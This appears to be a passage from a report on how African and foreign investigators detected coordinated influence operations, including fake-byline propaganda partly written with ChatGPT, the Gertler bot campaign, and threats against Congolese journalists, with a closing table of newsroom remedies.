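The war makes all of this more dangerous. The Committee to Protect Journalists described two cases from South Kivu in a July 2026 report, which allAfrica republished. In one, Anne Nanduhura, who works for Radio Tuungane in the besieged highland district of Minembwe, reported that government drone strikes had killed two people and injured six. The next day a caller told her, "Keep publishing your stories and you'll be killed." A second man repeated the threat two days later. After she reported that the army and the Wazalendo were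 blocking a supply route, someone messaged her that if they retook Minembwe, "you will be our woman". Drones had bombed her station twice in March.

Zachée Nabihazire Kalume, the director of Radio Faraja in the town of Sange, went into hiding in late June. A Wazalendo leader had sent him six threatening messages in four weeks and said he would burn down the station. The leader complained, among other things, that Radio Faraja had broadcast an army general's order for the Wazalendo to leave Sange. The order was real, and the general had issued it on the government's behalf.

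Journalists also came under pressure from a new rebel movement, the Front for the Refoundation of the Nation. On 4 November the Committee to Protect Journalists called on the movement to stop censoring Kamole FM and ensure the safety of the journalist Guillaume Munguakonkwa.

These cases show what armed men in the east will do over an accurate report of a drone strike or a public order, though none of these people was investigating an influence operation. A journalist who tried to find out who had paid for articles favouring Kinshasa would be trying to uncover a secret, and in Sange the men most likely to object would be the government's allies. The committee says that many journalists have left eastern Congo and that those who remain face threats from both sides. Journalists can do much of a network investigation from abroad, so some of those who left could perhaps do it more safely than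 their colleagues at home.

### The campaign for Dan Gertler

The campaign that Global Witness exposed in 2025 raises a different difficulty, because real Congolese newsrooms carried the misleading claim about Gertler.

It began with a private arbitration in Israel, in which two former investors demanded more than $1.6 billion from Gertler. In April 2024 the arbitrator rejected most of the claim but ordered him to pay $85 million plus interest and hand over some assets. The Platform to Protect Whistleblowers in Africa cited an Israeli newspaper's estimate that the total came to $248 million (PPLAAF (2025)). Bloomberg reported on the arbitration in July 2025, including Gertler's testimony about payments to Augustin Katumba Mwanke, once a close aide of Joseph Kabila.

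The arbitrator found no "compelling evidence" that some of those payments were bribes. He did not consider the payments that the US Department of Justice had already called bribes, and his decision was meant only to settle the dispute between the parties. But on the day of Bloomberg's article, AfricaNewsRDC and Scoop RDC reported that an authorised legal body had reviewed all the information about Gertler's activity in Congo and found no proven bribes. Other Congolese sites followed within days.

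The commenting began on 16 July, after Carbone Beni, an activist with about 155,000 followers on X, called for the sanctions to end. Global Witness found 40 accounts that replied to him with similar arguments. All were created in February 2025 and had posted on the same dates. Only one used a photograph of an identifiable person, and a reverse image search traced it to a fashion brand's website. Later that day all 40 replied to Jimmy Kande, the director of PPLAAF, with taunts such as "Gertler pays taxes, you only pay with words". Beni told Global Witness that his views were his own and that he couldn't control who replied to him. openDemocracy's *‘Bots’ spread disinformation campaign over sanctioned mining tycoon* says nothing suggests he was involved with the accounts.

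Some of this evidence is much better than the rest. Global Witness also noted that each account's email address began with the first two letters of its display name and apparently ended in Gmail, but many real people have addresses like that. The shared creation month is more suspicious, though less so if the researchers used it to decide which accounts belonged to the group. It's hard to think of an innocent reason for 40 accounts with no identifiable owners to all reply to the same two men on the same day.

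None of this shows who was behind the campaign. Gertler's spokesperson said the judgment "explicitly concludes that there was no evidence of corruption in our operations", and that reports reflecting this were accurate journalism. That claims more than the arbitrator found. The spokesperson also denied any media campaign in Congo about the arbitration, said Gertler's representatives had issued no press release on it, and attributed the articles to independent journalists' interest in the Bloomberg story. This denial is harder to dismiss. Several of the sites regularly favoured a communications executive who is believed to work for Gertler, but Global Witness found no evidence that he was responsible, and sites that publish identical text may have copied one another.

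Global Witness had a stake in the story. It belongs to Le Congo n'est pas à vendre ("Congo is not for sale"), the Congolese anti-corruption coalition that the accounts and some of the outlets attacked. After it published a report on Gertler in 2020, it was the target of an online smear campaign, which it later linked to a public relations firm. But its main evidence was public, so a sceptic could compare the articles and the replies.

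Kande and PPLAAF noticed the campaign before Global Witness did. Kande described a "digital army" of "pseudo-experts" and "media relays" on X on 16 July, and PPLAAF wrote about the campaign on 7 August. People in the region saw it within days because it was aimed at them. Global Witness added the list of accounts and the comparison of texts. As far as anyone knows, the French agency's network had no comparable target in Congo, so nobody had a personal reason to complain.

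None of the Congolese outlets answered Global Witness's questions about where the near-identical text came from. Scoop RDC sent an open letter, signed by people from 17 other outlets, that called the request for comment a "blatant attempt at intimidation". It also published the whole email with a staff member's picture and contact details, and several other sites used the picture too, according to allAfrica. A Congolese reporter asking the same questions would have been questioning colleagues and possible future employers, so an outside organisation can sometimes do this work more easily even if it is no more skilled.

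### Investigations elsewhere in Africa

Other African organisations have shown that they can trace a foreign influence operation. In 2017 the South African investigator Jean Le Roux identified hundreds of X accounts that posed as South Africans, several of them apparently run from India. They promoted a group of websites about "white monopoly capital", a political slogan there. The South African news outlet News24 then linked the sites to an Indian consultancy, but the operation could not be traced further, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Astroturfing, Twitterbots, Amplification* (2017). The Congo case also involved fake local accounts, sites with a hidden owner and a foreign company. The South African journalists identified the company without help from an AI developer but, like Anthropic, did not identify the client.

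The accounts were easier for investigators to detect because some posted 30 times a day about a national debate in South Africa.

Code for Africa has tried to make such work routine through its African Digital Democracy Observatory, a coalition that shares methods and resources for studying influence operations. Its partners include journalists, human rights groups, academic researchers, pollsters and companies that assess commercial risk (Code for Africa, 2023), a range of skills that few newsrooms could afford alone.

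Operation No Bell shows what the coalition can do once it has a lead. Meta found a Russian network on Facebook and alerted OpenAI, which banned a ChatGPT account used to write articles on African politics. Many appeared under the byline Dr Manuel Godsin. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists 53 articles with that byline and rates the operation at the low end of Category Four on the Breakout Scale, because real news sites had published some of its work.

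Code for Africa's analysts then asked the University of Oslo about the man's master's degree and learned that it offered no such programme and had no record of him. They found none of his books in catalogues. The institute that supposedly employed him claimed to date from 2022 but had registered its domain in 2025, and an email to its address bounced. A reverse image search connected his portrait to a law student in St Petersburg. The analysts confirmed 42 articles, which at least 27 sites in eight African countries had published a total of 77 times. Forty-five of the 77 were on platforms associated with one South African company, Independent Media. The Nigerian newspaper group Vanguard, which had itself published Godsin, carried Code for Africa's account in *AI ‘expert’ exposed* (2026). It removed his articles after the analysts contacted it.

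A newsroom can retract an article without investigating its author. In September 2025 Independent Media's papers ran a Godsin article claiming that Washington was secretly sending aid to Orania, a whites-only town in South Africa. On 3 October the *Sunday Independent* had to retract it in full. But nobody at the company seems to have asked who Godsin was, and his other work stayed online, where Code for Africa was still finding it five months later.

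The analysts used skills that any good reporter has, such as writing to a university. Newsrooms had lacked a reason to doubt this author. Somebody had become suspicious before the ban, though, since OpenAI cites one earlier online report that he did not exist.

Al Jazeera's investigation of invented journalists, *The ‘ghost reporters’ writing pro-Russian propaganda in West Africa* (Ritzen, 2025), started from private documents. It identified more than 15 writers with no trace of a career who had published at least 200 articles since 2021, mostly hostile to France and favourable to Russia. One of them, "Gregoire Cyrille Dongobada", had published at least 75. His portrait was a mirror image of a photograph of Jean Claude Sendeoli, a teacher and football referee in Bangui who had died in September 2020, five months before Dongobada's first article.

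Al Jazeera obtained WhatsApp messages in which a Togolese journalist offered articles by Dongobada and others to a newspaper in Burkina Faso. He paid about $80 for one and later mentioned a "client". The Word files contained text in Cyrillic script, which is odd for articles by French-speaking Africans, and one listed a Russian telephone number as the name of the last person to save it. The journalist denied acting as a middleman for an influence campaign and said he was helping colleagues get published. Ritzen points out that the number does not prove that its owner took part.

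None of the editors who spoke to Al Jazeera had ever talked to Dongobada. Philip Obaji, a Nigerian reporter who worked on the investigation, was shocked that local media had taken the money without checking the authors (AUBG's *Africa’s Ghost Reporters* (2025)). But a paper that is short of money has a strong incentive to accept $80 without phoning the author.

Truth Africa's *Who is Maria Alberto, and her ghost army of digital sockpuppets?* examines a group of fake Facebook profiles that praised Angola's ruling party and concludes that people, rather than software, ran them.

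Dubawa, a Nigerian fact-checking organisation, has built AI tools for checking claims. Its developers trained a model to recognise factual claims, then connected it to a database of fact-checks by Dubawa's journalists. Users can ask a chatbot on the website or on WhatsApp, and a separate tool extracts claims from recordings. In *Building AI That Knows Africa* (Ismail, 2026), Monsur Hussain, who led the project, says that the chatbot has verified more than 6,000 claims and that people in over 32 African countries have used it. These figures don't show how often its answers were right. GIJN reviewed African tools of this kind and found that the makers of one had trouble stopping it from inventing facts and getting it to understand African accents.

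A tool that monitors radio broadcasts could be very useful in Congo if it could process Lingala and Tshiluba. But Dubawa's tools, like the programme on Radio Okapi, check one claim at a time, so they would have been little help with an accurate article on a site with a hidden owner.

### Newsrooms in the United States, France and Brazil

The Congo case does not show that African newsrooms are unusually bad at detection. The network also targeted readers in the United States, France and Brazil, where newsrooms are richer and safer. Anthropic credits none of those newsrooms with a tip, and the French and Brazilian coverage found so far came after its disclosure. Someone may have warned about a single site earlier without realising that it belonged to a network. Searching fact-checkers' archives in the three countries for the sample domains would show fairly quickly whether anyone did.

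France is the most useful comparison because the agency was French and NewsGuard was already looking for fake French news sites at the time. If NewsGuard also missed the agency's French sites, a shortage of money or training in Congo cannot be the main explanation.

A network with so few readers is a poor test of any newsroom's ability to detect fake news. If a well-equipped newsroom has a 5 per cent chance of noticing something this obscure and a badly equipped one has a 1 per cent chance, they will miss it 95 and 99 per cent of the time. Learning that a newsroom missed it therefore raises the odds that it is badly equipped by a factor of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Tolerance.ca's headline about journalists who had never known about the network would most likely have been just as true of journalists in Lyon.

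Congo seems to depend on outsiders more than South Africa or Nigeria does. In April 2020, before the Gertler campaign, American researchers at DFRLab uncovered Facebook pages that promoted a Congolese politician, Honoré Mvula. Facebook's investigation expanded the list to 51 pages and 63 profiles run by at least six people, and some of the pages posed as independent news or fact-checking organisations (DFRLab's *Inauthentic Facebook pages rebranded to promote DRC politician* (2020)). Three known cases are too few to prove much, and Congolese journalists may have exposed others that never reached the foreign press. But it is a reasonable guess that no team in the country had both the people and the money to look for networks full time.

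There may be other campaigns to find. OpenAI also banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, and the user of one account had asked ChatGPT about an information campaign focused on Congo. OpenAI could not find any activity on the ground that matched Rybar's plans for Africa.

### What newsrooms could do

The available remedies vary considerably in price, and some of the most popular would have missed this network. The costs below are rough estimates.

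| Remedy | Main cost | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Calling unknown authors before publishing them | Perhaps half an hour per author | Invented writers who submit to real newsrooms |
| Searching the newsroom's archive for known fake domains | About a day | Links to the network, once somebody has exposed it |
| Alerts for new pages that mention M23 or Uvira | A few minutes a day | Unfamiliar outlets covering the war |
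| A shared program that compares articles across sites | A part-time technician and a small server | Near-identical articles published together |
| Training in network investigation | Months of each reporter's time | Linked registrations, hosting and accounts |
| A chatbot for the public | Development and constant human review | False claims, especially ones already checked |

Calling authors is generally the most useful check for the effort it takes. It would have stopped both Godsin and Dongobada at most papers that tried it. It would not have stopped the French agency, which published articles under invented reporters' names on its own sites and didn't need to convince an editor.

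Alerts could supply the list of sites that a comparison program needs to watch, as Google Alerts did for Jean-Marc Manach in France. A reporter who saw an unknown "local paper" from Brazil writing about Uvira would add it to the list. The program might then have detected the burst of near-copies on 11 September 2025 the same day, if the list had already included at least two of the sites involved.

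A network that spans six continents leaves the same traces in each country, so one regional team could watch for them on behalf of twenty newsrooms and call them when it found something. That makes more sense than having every newsroom in Kinshasa do this separately. Code for Africa already has most of the skills. The newsrooms would contribute people with local knowledge that a regional team lacks, who can tell whether a town has a newspaper by a given name.

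Training is slower but lasts longer. Dubawa's 2026 fellowship covers open-source investigation as well as fact-checking. In April, Dubawa reported on a study that found the programme had promoted fact-checking "despite harsh newsroom realities". But reporters who return to a desk that demands several stories a day will have little chance to use what they learned, so funders who pay for training should probably also pay for some of the reporters' time afterwards.

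Global Witness put more of the burden on the platforms. In recommendations reproduced by allAfrica, it asked that platforms be required to disclose when they remove coordinated fake accounts and to publish data on the networks behind them. This would cost newsrooms almost nothing, and it would have identified the commenting accounts for them. But it works only after a platform has found the accounts, and X had left the agency's accounts up long enough for Anthropic to map them.

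Governments can also act, but their most drastic measures are the least suited to this problem. *Africa Facing Down Disinformation* (2026), a study by the African digital rights organisation Paradigm Initiative, finds that internet shutdowns and mass surveillance violate international human rights standards. A shutdown in Congo would have stopped listeners from looking up Radio Okapi's checks while the agency in France kept publishing to everyone else.
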